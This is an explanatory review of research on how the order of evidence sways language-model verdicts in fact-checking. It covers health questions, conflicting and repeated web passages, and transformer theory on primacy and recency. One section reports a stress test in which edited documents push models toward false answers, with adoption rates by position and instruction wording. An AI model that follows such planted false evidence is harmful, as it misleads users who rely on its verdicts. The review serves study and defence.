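The five models in the fact-checking test are well behind the strongest of 2026. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 design with newer models. They put the useful document in five different positions among twenty and asked 500 questions in each language. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Two points is about ten questions, and some gap between the best and worst of five positions will arise by chance, so position may explain little of the smaller gaps. Most of the curves of accuracy against position still had a slight U shape.

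The gaps were sometimes larger in other languages. In Arabic, the gap was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 but only 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In this mode, the models' scores varied less with position.

The small gap for GPT-5.2 is only indirect evidence about how it would perform at fact-checking. Qwen3-8B had a gap of just 3.5 points in this test, yet it lost at least 13 points on FEVEROUS. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues filled out each prompt with randomly chosen documents, which make the one with the answer fairly easy to spot. Another is that a verdict requires comparing the evidence with the claim, while many of these questions need only a name or a date.

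These tests all measure how well a model uses correct evidence. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, respond to wrong evidence. They began with questions that each system could answer without documents, then supplied a text edited to support a false answer and counted how often the system adopted that answer. They placed the false answer near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of the text, and kept the documents in the same order.

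Systems instructed to trust the documents adopted the false answer to TriviaQA quiz questions 37.0 per cent of the time on average when it appeared near the end, 31.4 per cent near the beginning and 30.3 per cent in the middle. Two other datasets gave the same ranking. The effect varied by system, with GPT-5.6 staying at 20 to 21 per cent in every position and Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 12.6 per cent in the middle to 19.1 per cent at the end. When Zhou and colleagues examined two models more closely, they confirmed that the end had more influence than the middle, but could not confirm that the beginning did.

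With unedited text, the seven systems that Zhou and colleagues tested through APIs averaged between 89 and 92 per cent accuracy wherever the answer appeared. Under the same strict instruction, they adopted false answers on average about 20 per cent of the time when those answers appeared at the beginning or in the middle, and 25 per cent when they appeared at the end. A developer who tested such a system only with accurate evidence could easily miss this increase.

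The wording of the instruction had a larger effect than the position of the evidence. The strict version told the systems to treat the documents as the main source of truth even when they seemed mistaken, while a softer version let prior knowledge override them. Averaged over systems and positions, the strict version raised the adoption of false answers by 10.9 to 13.5 points, depending on the dataset. In one case, where the edited text supported *Uncharted*, the model kept the correct answer, *Tomb Raider*, under the soft instruction but not under the strict one.

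## What happens when true and false documents swap places?

The model's answer often changes. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six language models one correct and one incorrect web page for each of 920 health questions, then reversed the order. On average, the models were right 82.5 per cent of the time with the correct page first and 71.4 per cent with it second. Other experiments found that the later source has more influence, and some models barely react to order.

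In most of the position tests described so far, one passage held the answer and the rest were filler. Here both documents address the question and contradict each other, so the model has to choose between them. A verifier given the BBC and Mehr reports on Paul Pogba would have to make the same kind of choice.

### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of claims whose verdict changes when only the order of the evidence changes. It can be much larger than the change in accuracy. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, and reversing the order of the evidence turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right. Its accuracy stays the same, but its flip rate is 20 per cent.

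When only two answers are possible, as in the health questions, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The two measures are then connected. Let a be the share of questions that a model gets right only when the correct document comes first, and b the share it gets right only when the correct document comes second. Then

flip rate = a + b

accuracy difference = a − b

Han and colleagues report an average flip rate of 18.6 per cent and an average accuracy difference of 11.1 points. The models therefore got about 14.9 per cent of the questions right only when the correct document came first, and about 3.7 per cent right only when it came second. They were right in both orders on roughly 68 per cent of the questions and wrong in both on roughly 14 per cent.

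McNemar's test shows whether an accuracy difference like this could be due to chance. It uses only the questions that the model answered correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. If order had no overall effect on accuracy, the correct answer to each of these questions would be equally likely to come from either order. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability is below 5 per cent.

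McNemar's test doesn't measure how many answers flipped. The imaginary verifier above, with ten flips each way, would show no significant effect, even though one in five of its verdicts would depend on the order of the evidence.

### 920 health questions

The questions come from HealthContradict, a dataset built on a series of public contests on searching for health information. Each question has a known yes-or-no answer and is paired with two ordinary web pages, one that supports the answer and one that contradicts it. For a question about the dangers of vaping, for example, one page warns of a lung disease called "popcorn lung" and the other says vaping is harmless.

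The models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer only yes or no from the given text, then the question, then the two pages. Han and colleagues took whichever answer, "yes" or "no", the model assigned the higher probability as the next word, so random sampling did not cause the flips.

In the table below, accuracy and flip rate are percentages. The last two columns count the questions, out of 920, on which the answer flipped. Because the two pages take opposite sides, a flip shows whether the model agreed with the first page or the second. If it was right only when the correct page came first, it agreed with the first page both times. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, so rounding may put them off by one or so.

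| Model | No documents | Correct first | Incorrect first | Flip rate | Agreed with first page | Agreed with second page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 25.1 | 157 | 74 |
| Meditron3-8B | 83.4 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 16.5 | 109 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 25.2 | 205 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 86.6 | 72.9 | 16.7 | 140 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 16.5 | 146 | 6 |
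| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 11.4 | 62 | 43 |

All six models were more accurate with the correct page first. For five of them, McNemar's test gives a probability of less than one in ten million that chance alone would produce so uneven a split. For Qwen3.5-9B, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as its 62 to 43 about 8 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy may therefore not depend on order, although about one in nine of its answers changed with the order.

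The models differ more than their averages suggest. When swapping the pages changed Qwen3-8B's answer, its answers almost always matched whichever page came first. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer more often, but on about a third of those questions its answers matched the second page. A single model can evidently show primacy on one question and recency on another.

Without any documents, the models averaged 82.4 per cent, almost exactly what they scored with both pages and the correct one first. Putting the incorrect page first lowered the average by 11 points. Three of the six models did better with the two pages than with no documents when the correct page came first, but all six did worse when the incorrect page came first. If a search ranked the correct page first half the time, average accuracy would be about 77 per cent, some five points lower than with no documents.

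Retrieval can still improve accuracy, which rose to 91.6 per cent when the prompt contained only the correct page. With only the incorrect page, accuracy fell to 42.5 per cent, so an incorrect web page often led the models to misjudge claims they would have judged correctly without it.

### Confidence is a poor warning

A system could tolerate some wrong answers if the model gave them low confidence. Han and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight. It would be zero if confidence matched accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence were right 80 per cent of the time.

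The average calibration error was 8.4 points with the correct page first and 16.8 points with the incorrect page first. The error was larger because putting the incorrect page first lowered accuracy by 11.1 points but average confidence by only 1.1. An exception was Meditron3-8B, a model adapted for medicine, which was slightly better calibrated with the incorrect page first.

Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 75 per cent of the time when the correct page came first and 65 per cent when the incorrect page came first. Random confidence scores would give 50 per cent. Abstaining whenever confidence is low would therefore miss many errors, so Han and colleagues developed a separate score for deciding when to abstain.

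For the question "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", the dataset's answer is yes. The correct page recommends workouts because they can raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, another fat in the blood. The incorrect page says that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol" but strengthens the heart and circulation. Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the incorrect page did, with confidence rounding to 100 per cent both times.

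A careful reader might see little conflict between these two pages. Exercise could improve the balance of fats in the blood without directly lowering cholesterol, and the correct page never quite says that exercise lowers total cholesterol. Some flips may come from ambiguous questions that were forced into a yes-or-no format. That ambiguity would justify an uncertain answer, but not two opposite answers given with complete confidence.

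### More documents, and repeated ones

A search on a disputed subject usually returns more than two documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) studies larger sets using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web passages, about nine per question and almost evenly split between the two sides. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which include "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" To find passages for each side, Naphade turned every question into two opposite statements and searched Google for both.

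Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so Naphade could not measure accuracy and instead compared a model's answers before and after it read the passages. Naphade calls a change in the answer a "flip", but this differs from the flip rate above because the evidence itself changes, not only its order.

Naphade tested for an order effect by giving models one passage that agreed with their earlier answer and one that opposed it, in both orders. The models kept their earlier answer more often when the agreeing passage came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5 per cent. If that means percentage points, it can be compared with the accuracy differences in the health experiment, since both subtract the cases where a model agrees with the second document from those where it agrees with the first. The effect would then be weaker than in five of the six models Han and colleagues tested,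 all of which are much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B.

When Naphade asked directly, the models recognised that the passages conflicted about 90 per cent of the time or more, and they assigned passages to the correct side at least 76 per cent of the time. They were much worse at explaining their own answers. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model named the right passage on 26 per cent of the questions, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine passages, so its account was a poor guide to what had influenced its answer.

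Repetition had a stronger effect than order. For another 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that all opposed its earlier answer. In one version the passages came from different sources, and in the other they were rewordings of a single passage. Ten independent sources are better evidence than one source in ten versions, but all four models changed their answers more often in response to the rewordings:

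| Model | Changed answer, different sources | Changed answer, one source reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With 200 questions, the smaller gaps could be partly due to chance, although all four are in the same direction. There may also be a simpler explanation than repetition. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and they may state their position more plainly than the original passages, which were extracts from web pages. Naphade's labelling models rated three-quarters of those extracts as weak. Naphade did not test one rewrite against one original, so this explanation is a guess.

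With only one or two passages, different sources persuaded Llama-3.1-70B more than rewordings did, but rewordings overtook them as the number of passages grew. When the prompt already contained a passage on each side, all the models needed more evidence to change their answers, and repetition had less effect. In that setting, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different sources than to rewordings, but some smaller models still responded more to rewordings.

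Fact-checkers routinely deal with repeated claims. When a packet is full of rewrites of one unsupported report, like the rumour about Pogba, the same false claim appears near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, so reordering the passages would do little to help.

### When the later source wins

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen families and found the opposite order effect. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. They placed up to two short statements before each question, one attributed to a document and one to the user. For a question about where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, the statements might be "The answer is bank, documents say" and "The answer is department store, I assume."

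Li, Chu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate what share of the outcome depended on the document, the user and the language model's own knowledge. On the everyday questions, when the document's statement came before the user's, the median share was 22 per cent for the document and 29 per cent for the user. When the order was reversed, the document's share rose to 36 per cent and the user's fell to 20 per cent. The mathematics questions gave a similar result. In each case, the statement closest to the question had more influence, and the share for the language model's own knowledge changed little.

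These shares can't be compared with the 11 points from the health questions because they don't measure accuracy. If anything, they understate the effect of order. Each estimate combined nine versions of a question, and five contained one statement or none, so they were identical in both orders. Two of the other four contained statements that agreed with each other.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) also found that models tend to follow the evidence that comes later. Seven open models predicted whether a risk, measured from 0 to 1, would next be above or below 0.5. They received a series of readings and a written summary that pointed in opposite directions. The data were artificial, so the researchers could control which source was correct and why.

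In one version, the two sources covered different periods and the more recent one was always correct. For example, a patient's readings might be high from 14:02 to 14:09, while a summary for 14:26 to 14:33 describes the risk as low, and the question is about 14:34. Most models took the times into account and did well, but accuracy was generally higher when the newer source also came later in the prompt. This could be because people normally report events in chronological order, so putting the newer source first is unusual. However, evidence placed later in the prompt also had more influence when both sources covered the same period and had no chronological order.

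The largest effect came from a third kind of evidence, a forecast from an outside tool that was always wrong. When the correct observations came first and the forecast last, the Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma often got almost no answers right. They did much better when the observations came last. Position can't be the only reason for such low scores, because the forecast stated the answer directly, while the models had to interpret the observations. Order hardly affected Gemma when the sources differed only in age.

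Fact-checkers often have to weigh older sources against newer ones, as with the first reports about Pogba and his later denial. Putting the newest report last would help a verifier that gives extra weight to the last passage, while putting it first would help one that favours the first passage.

### Models that react less to order

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, found that neither order of true and false evidence worked better for all twelve models. The evidence was text passages and entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". One kind was correct and the other false, and the prompt included a warning that they might conflict. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave exactly the right answer when the correct evidence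 came first. A negative number means the model did better with the correct evidence last.

| Model | False triples, correct text | Correct triples, false text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +8.5 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.7 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −3.7 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | −2.6 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | −3.6 | −1.1 |
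| GPT-5.1 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| o3-mini | +0.2 | +0.9 |

Across all twelve models and both conditions, half of the 24 differences were positive. Mistral 7B did better with the correct evidence first in both conditions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with it last in both. Llama-3.1-8B did better with the text before the triples, whichever was correct, so for this model the order of the two formats may have mattered more than the order of true and false evidence.

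The three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3-mini and the two in thinking mode) were steadier. Swapping the documents changed their scores by an average of about 2 points in either direction, compared with about 5 for the other nine models. With 802 questions, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The steadiest model was o3-mini. GPT-5.1 looks equally steady in the table, but on a second measure, which gives partial credit, it scored almost 5 points higher with the correct text last.

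For o3-mini, the presence of false evidence mattered far more than its position. The model gave exactly the right answer to 87 per cent of the questions when all the evidence was correct, but to only 38 per cent when the triples were false.

Part of that loss may reflect the scoring. When GPT-4o was asked where Nixon died and given a triple that said New York and a passage that said Los Angeles, it named both cities. Exact match counts that answer as wrong, although naming both is arguably sensible when the evidence conflicts. A fact-checker with a "conflicting evidence" label could be marked correct for much the same answer.

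*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports a further experiment, in which models received a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene, and up to sixteen results from published research. The models had to estimate the probability that the hypothesis was true. Rearranging the results changed their estimates, although it should not have.

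Igoe and colleagues measured the effect in decibans, where ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. They trained three versions of a Qwen3 model for the task, and the one with the most accurate forecasts also gave the most extra weight to early evidence, at 1.01 decibans. A shift of that size would move an estimate from 50 to about 56 per cent. When a model wrote out its reasoning first, the extra weight it gave early evidence fell by about half a deciban, both before and after the training.

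The same version had a larger problem with conflicting evidence. The combined weight of a supporting result and a refuting result should equal the sum of their separate weights. For this version, the combined weight was off by 4.16 decibans, enough to change the odds by a factor of 2.6. The other two trained versions were off by less than one deciban. The best forecaster in a group of models can therefore also be the least consistent at combining evidence.

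### Why do the results disagree?

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, so something about the tasks or prompts must matter too. Qwen3-8B agreed with the first page on 146 of the 152 health questions where its answer flipped. Li, Chu and colleagues included the same model in their tests, as did Carletti and colleagues, and both groups report that later evidence generally had more influence.

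One obvious difference between the studies is where they put the question. Han et al. and Naphade put it before the documents, and the first document had the advantage in both experiments. Li, Chu et al. and Carletti et al. put it after the evidence, and the last source had the advantage in both. Perhaps a model gives more weight to the source nearest the question, but this is conjecture because each study kept the question in one place.

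The studies also differ in several other ways that could produce the same split, including the length of their texts. The two that found primacy used pages or paragraphs from the web, with an average of 384 words per passage in GroupQA. The two that found recency used single sentences or short artificial summaries and readings. A model may form a view from a long first document that the second must overturn, but have little time to form one between two adjacent sentences, though this is also conjecture. An experiment that moved the question but kept the same documents and models would separate the two explanations.

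If the question's position determines which evidence a model favours, existing fact-checkers should favour different evidence. With AIC CTU's prompt, which ends with the claim, the model would favour the last source, although other text separates that source from the claim. With Singhal and colleagues' prompt, which puts the claim before the extracted answers, the model would favour the first answer.

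Thinking models present another difficulty, because most of the experiments with strong order effects required an immediate answer of one word or letter. Han and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of two Qwen models to get such answers. The smaller differences among reasoning models, and the half-deciban reduction in the biology experiment, suggest that reasoning before the answer helps. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the answers by less than half a percentage point on average, but the model had already answered before it was asked to reason, so it may simply have produced reasons for that answer.

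### From questions to claims

A yes-or-no question is easy to turn into a claim. "Can exercise lower cholesterol?" becomes "Exercise can lower cholesterol", and the answers yes and no become supported and refuted. The health experiment also used real web pages that contradict each other, so it resembles fact-checking more than the experiments with artificial statements do. Its result applies most directly to a verifier that receives one good and one bad source and must choose between supported and refuted.

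Most verifiers can choose from more than two labels. If "conflicting evidence" is one of them, a model might give that verdict in both orders, which would eliminate some of the flips. But more labels also allow more kinds of flips. A model could switch from "refuted" to "not enough information" when the order changes, as it might for the claim that Shakira is Canadian. A flip could also go from one wrong verdict to another, so the simple arithmetic for yes-or-no answers would no longer apply.

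Retrieved evidence also differs from the pairs used in these experiments. A packet of eight or ten passages may include several that support the claim, one that refutes it and some that are irrelevant, and the pair experiments don't show how position matters in such a mixture. Naphade also left out web addresses and publication dates so that the models had only the text to use. A source label such as "BBC" gives a verifier a reason to prefer a report regardless of its position, although the models in these experiments often failed to use good reasons in their prompts.

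The health questions date from contests held between 2019 and 2022, and the models could answer more than four in five of them without any documents. A model would have no such prior knowledge of something that happened this morning to weigh against a false report. Order might matter more for claims like that than it did for the health questions, but none of these experiments used claims too recent for the models to know about.

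## Why would a model that reads everything be swayed by position?

A language model processes every word in its prompt, but a word's position affects how much it can influence the answer. Part of this imbalance comes from the transformer's design, which lets early text influence everything after it and gives the latest text the most direct route to the answer. Training adds to it by teaching the model where useful information usually appears. Researchers have proved that the design produces this imbalance in simplified models, and have created or reversed it in real ones by changing the training data. Nobody appears to have traced a fact-checking verdict to either cause.

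### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of layers. Small models have about 24 layers and large ones 80 or so. Attention is the step in each layer that passes information between tokens. To revise the list for one token, the layer gives every token it can use a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

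weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all usable tokens

It then mixes information from those tokens in these proportions. In "Pogba said he was staying", a high weight on "Pogba" adds information about the footballer to the list for "he". The exponential function is never zero, so even an irrelevant token gets some weight.

Nothing in this formula depends on order. Order enters through two additions, the causal mask and the positional encoding.

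The causal mask is a rule that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Without it, a model learning to predict the next token could look ahead and copy that token. The mask also means that the passages in a fact-checker's packet don't get equal treatment. If the BBC report on Pogba comes before the Mehr report, the model can use the BBC's text when it processes Mehr's, but not the other way round. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the usual intuition for why this favours early text, which is that the earlier a token comes, the more tokens after it draw on it, and each of those can pass its information on.

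### Four passages and two layers

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of four passages is a single token and the model answers from the list at the last position. Suppose also that all relevance scores are equal, so each position mixes everything it can use in equal parts.

After one layer, position one contains only passage one. Position two is half passage one and half passage two, position three is a third of each of the first three passages, and position four is a quarter of each of the four. So far, the last position weights all the passages equally.

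The second layer mixes these mixtures. The last position takes a quarter of each, and passage one is present in all of them, so its share is

1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.52

The share for passage j is 1/4 times the sum of 1/i for i from j to 4. This gives 52 per cent for passage one, 27 for passage two, 15 for passage three and 6 for passage four. Passage one has more than eight times the influence of passage four, although neither layer scored it higher.

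*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the exact formula for any number of tokens and layers. With a third layer, passage one's share rises to 72 per cent and passage four's falls to 2 per cent.

These percentages are not estimates for a real verifier. A trained model's relevance scores are far from equal, and a passage that bears directly on the claim can receive much more than an equal share. Real passages contain hundreds of tokens, and the prompt also includes instructions and the claim. The calculation omits two parts of a transformer that favour later text.

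### What favours the end

A real layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's result to a token's existing list instead of replacing it, so each position keeps much of its own content. The model also uses positional encoding, which gives the attention step information about where tokens stand. ALiBi, a simple version, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, so nearby text gets more weight. Llama and Qwen models use RoPE, which rotates the numbers behind the scores by an angle that depends on position. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that RoPE can also favour nearby text, though much more weakly than ALiBi.

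The table adds each of these to the four-passage example. The shares are rounded percentages.

| Version of the example | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Three layers | 72 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Two layers, each position keeps half its old content | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |
| Two layers, weight halves with each step back | 18 | 24 | 29 | 28 |

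With a residual connection, the shares form a U. The mask favours passage one, passage four keeps much of its own content, and passage three gets the least. Halving the weight with each step back removes passage one's advantage but produces a hump instead of a U. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks without residual connections. In these networks, the most influential position is some distance before the end. It moves toward the start as layers are added and toward the end as the preference for nearby text gets stronger.

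The mask and a preference for nearby text can still produce a U if each layer changes the tokens only slightly. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) proves this for a model in which every token is a point moving around a circle, pulled by the tokens before it and most strongly by the nearest. The paper measures how well the last token's final point on the circle reveals where an earlier token started on it. For a long prompt of random tokens, plotting this measure against the earlier token's place in the prompt gives a U with a single lowest point, as long as the layers' combined effect stays below a limit that depends on how steeply the pull weakens with distance.

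Their model has no trained weights, and they call it "intentionally caricatural". *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) studies a model closer to a full transformer and reaches a weaker conclusion. The mask can favour the beginning and the residual connections can preserve an advantage for the end, but neither forces a U by itself, because the outcome also depends on the trained weights and the data. This fits the experiments, in which some models showed a U and others favoured only one end.

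### Do real models follow the theory?

Researchers have tested these ideas by measuring influence, meaning how much the output changes when they slightly alter the numbers for one input token. Chowdhury measured it in a small, untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and random weights. Influence plotted by token position already formed a U that closely matched the formula, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The U was deeper in the fully trained version. The most influential positions had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential before training and 1,000 times afterwards.

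Much of the advantage at the end goes to the last token, which is unlikely to be evidence in a fact-checking prompt. Chowdhury found that training spreads this advantage over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the prompt. In AIC CTU's prompt, most of the benefit may therefore go to the text after the sources. The four-passage example exaggerates how much the last passage gains, because its prompt ends with passage four.

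In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested a similar theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each layer's attention changes the existing lists, then combined this with the mask and the positional encoding to predict how influence would vary by position. They scored each prediction by the average distance its influence would have to move to match the measured pattern, as a share of the prompt's length. The average error was 0.09 for their theory and 0.62 for one without residual connections.

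A close match in shape could still be a coincidence, so they also made the attention step stronger or weaker in six of the models and checked whether the influence of early and late tokens changed as predicted. It changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections helps cause the imbalance in influence, at least in the short, 256-token prompts they mainly used.

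*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that depth favours early text. The researchers moved the same words through every position of a ten-word window in four models and measured each position's importance at each layer. The last two positions accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the total importance in the early layers and nearly all of it in the last layer, while the first positions had a modest advantage that faded. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern, so it did not depend on the text's meaning.

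The two findings are compatible because Rahimi and colleagues measured the importance of what each position contains at a given layer, which by then includes information from earlier words. A model predicts the next word from the last position alone, so any useful information from earlier positions has to reach it by the final layer. Likewise, in the four-passage example, the answer comes entirely from position four but consists mostly of passage one.

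The bigger weakness of all this work is that it measures influence, which can differ from accuracy. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2025) measured both in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text and have no causal mask. The models had to infer a rule, such as "choose the adjective", from ten useful examples placed among forty irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the useful examples came right before the question and fell steadily as they moved further away. Yet the influence of the examples was U-shaped, higher at the start and end than in the middle. A researcher who measured only influence would have overestimated how much the earliest examples helped.

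Accuracy also varies far less than influence. The small Qwen2 model showed a thousandfold difference in influence, but a difference that large doesn't make a model a thousand times worse at using the middle of its prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy on simple questions varied by only about two points. Trained models can evidently find relevant text in unfavourable positions much of the time. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work.

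### What training adds

Training experiments can establish causes more directly, because a researcher can build two models that differ only in their training data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) borrowed the tasks in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* from research on human memory. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns.

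Salvatore and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models and a Llama model on two tasks that involved recalling a list of words. In the first, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order. All three learned to do this almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first word. In the second, they had to repeat only the last one to seven words, so the last word was needed every time and the seventh from last only occasionally. The models recalled the later words better. When trained on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle, a U-shaped pattern. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end.

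The training requirements thus directly explained the advantage of the end, but not that of the beginning, because repeating the whole list makes every word equally important. To test whether reading direction was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time from left to right, also favoured the beginning. T5, in which each input word can draw on the words on both sides, was equally likely to start from any part of the list.

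T5 differs from the other networks in more than its reading direction, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the causal mask. Wu and colleagues tested the mask more directly by training small networks with and without it. Each network received eight labelled items and had to output the label of the one that matched a final item. In the training data, the matching item was always first or last, equally often. Without any positional encoding, the network with the mask learned to favour the first item but not the last, while the network without the mask showed no such preference. With a positional encoding, networks learned to favour both ends and did worst when the matching item was in the middle.

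When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks with the mask still favoured the beginning, more strongly with more layers, but no U appeared. In these experiments, the mask was enough to produce primacy, but the U also required training data that rewarded attention to both ends. This seems to conflict with Chowdhury's finding that the U exists before training. Wu and colleagues analysed networks without residual connections and measured accuracy instead of influence. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

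Salvatore and colleagues also studied attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the prompt. When they disabled the layers where the first token drew the most attention, the models got worse at repeating whole lists, especially the first word, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer showed a U-shaped recall curve. Performance hardly changed when the task was to recall only the last few words. This suggests that sinks help produce primacy, but disabling entire layers also removes much else. In a fact-checker, the first token usually belongs to the instructions, so a sink there would not directly favour the first passage.

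Training can also override the tendencies that come from a model's design. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models to search for documents, four of them without a causal mask. They trained each model in four versions, with the relevant text at the beginning of the documents, in the middle, at the end, or equally often in all three places. All eight came to favour whichever position their training had favoured. When ModernBERT-base was trained with the relevant text at the beginning, its search score was 43 per cent lower at its worst position than at its best, compared with only 9 per cent lower after balanced training.

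These are embedding models of the kind that find passages for a fact-checker, and the positions are places within a document, so the result is not direct evidence about verdicts. It does suggest why many search models favour passages that open with the relevant sentence. Yu and colleagues point out that news articles put their main facts first and that relevant text in the MS MARCO training collection also tends to come early. Liu, Gu and colleagues suspect something similar in models that read retrieved passages, because training examples often contain a single passage or put the right one first. They recommend spreading the answers across all positions in the training examples, but did not train a model to test this.

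### From influence to a verdict

Research on fact-checking has measured the effects of position but hasn't explained them. Bernardelle and colleagues mention architecture and training as possible reasons for the differences they measured, but they compared finished models that differ in both, so their results can't show which one matters, or whether the cause is something else.

The theories also don't predict which of two conflicting documents a model will follow. In the health experiment, the models answered immediately after the second page, so a preference for nearby text should have favoured that page, but most models favoured the first. The causal mask could explain this, but it doesn't explain why other experiments found the opposite, since they included one of the same models, Qwen3-8B, with the same mask and positional encoding.

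Piskorz and colleagues provide some support for the conjecture that a model favours whichever source is nearest the question. When they moved the question to different places in the prompt, their diffusion models did best when the useful examples were close to it, wherever it was. But the blank for the answer moved with the question, so the models may have favoured text near the answer instead. In an ordinary language model, the question and the answer can be far apart, because the answer always comes at the end.

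A direct test would start with claims whose verdicts flip when two passages swap places. A researcher could then adjust the strength of attention in the same verifier, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did in their models, or retrain it on examples with the evidence spread evenly across positions. The result to measure would be how many of the flips disappear.

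## How much does order matter in a working system?

On average, order seems to matter less than the experiments described so far suggest. Most of those experiments controlled what surrounded the evidence, while a working system has to use whatever its search returns. In tests with real search results, changing the order has moved average accuracy by about three points at most, and poor retrieval can lower it far more. But the average can stay about the same while some verdicts become right and others become wrong, and some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same.

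### Misleading passages rank highly too

The best argument that order matters little comes from Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general term for giving a language model retrieved text to work from. Their argument is about distractors, passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. To measure how misleading a distractor is, they gave a model the question and that one passage, with an instruction to decline if the answer wasn't there. The passage's distracting effect is

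1 − (probability that the model declines)

They call a passage a hard distractor if this is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2.

Qwen2.5-7B answered between 79.0 and 82.7 per cent of questions correctly, depending on where the one relevant passage stood among four weak distractors. Replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and by more when the hard distractor came last. Misleading passages therefore have more effect in the same positions where relevant passages do.

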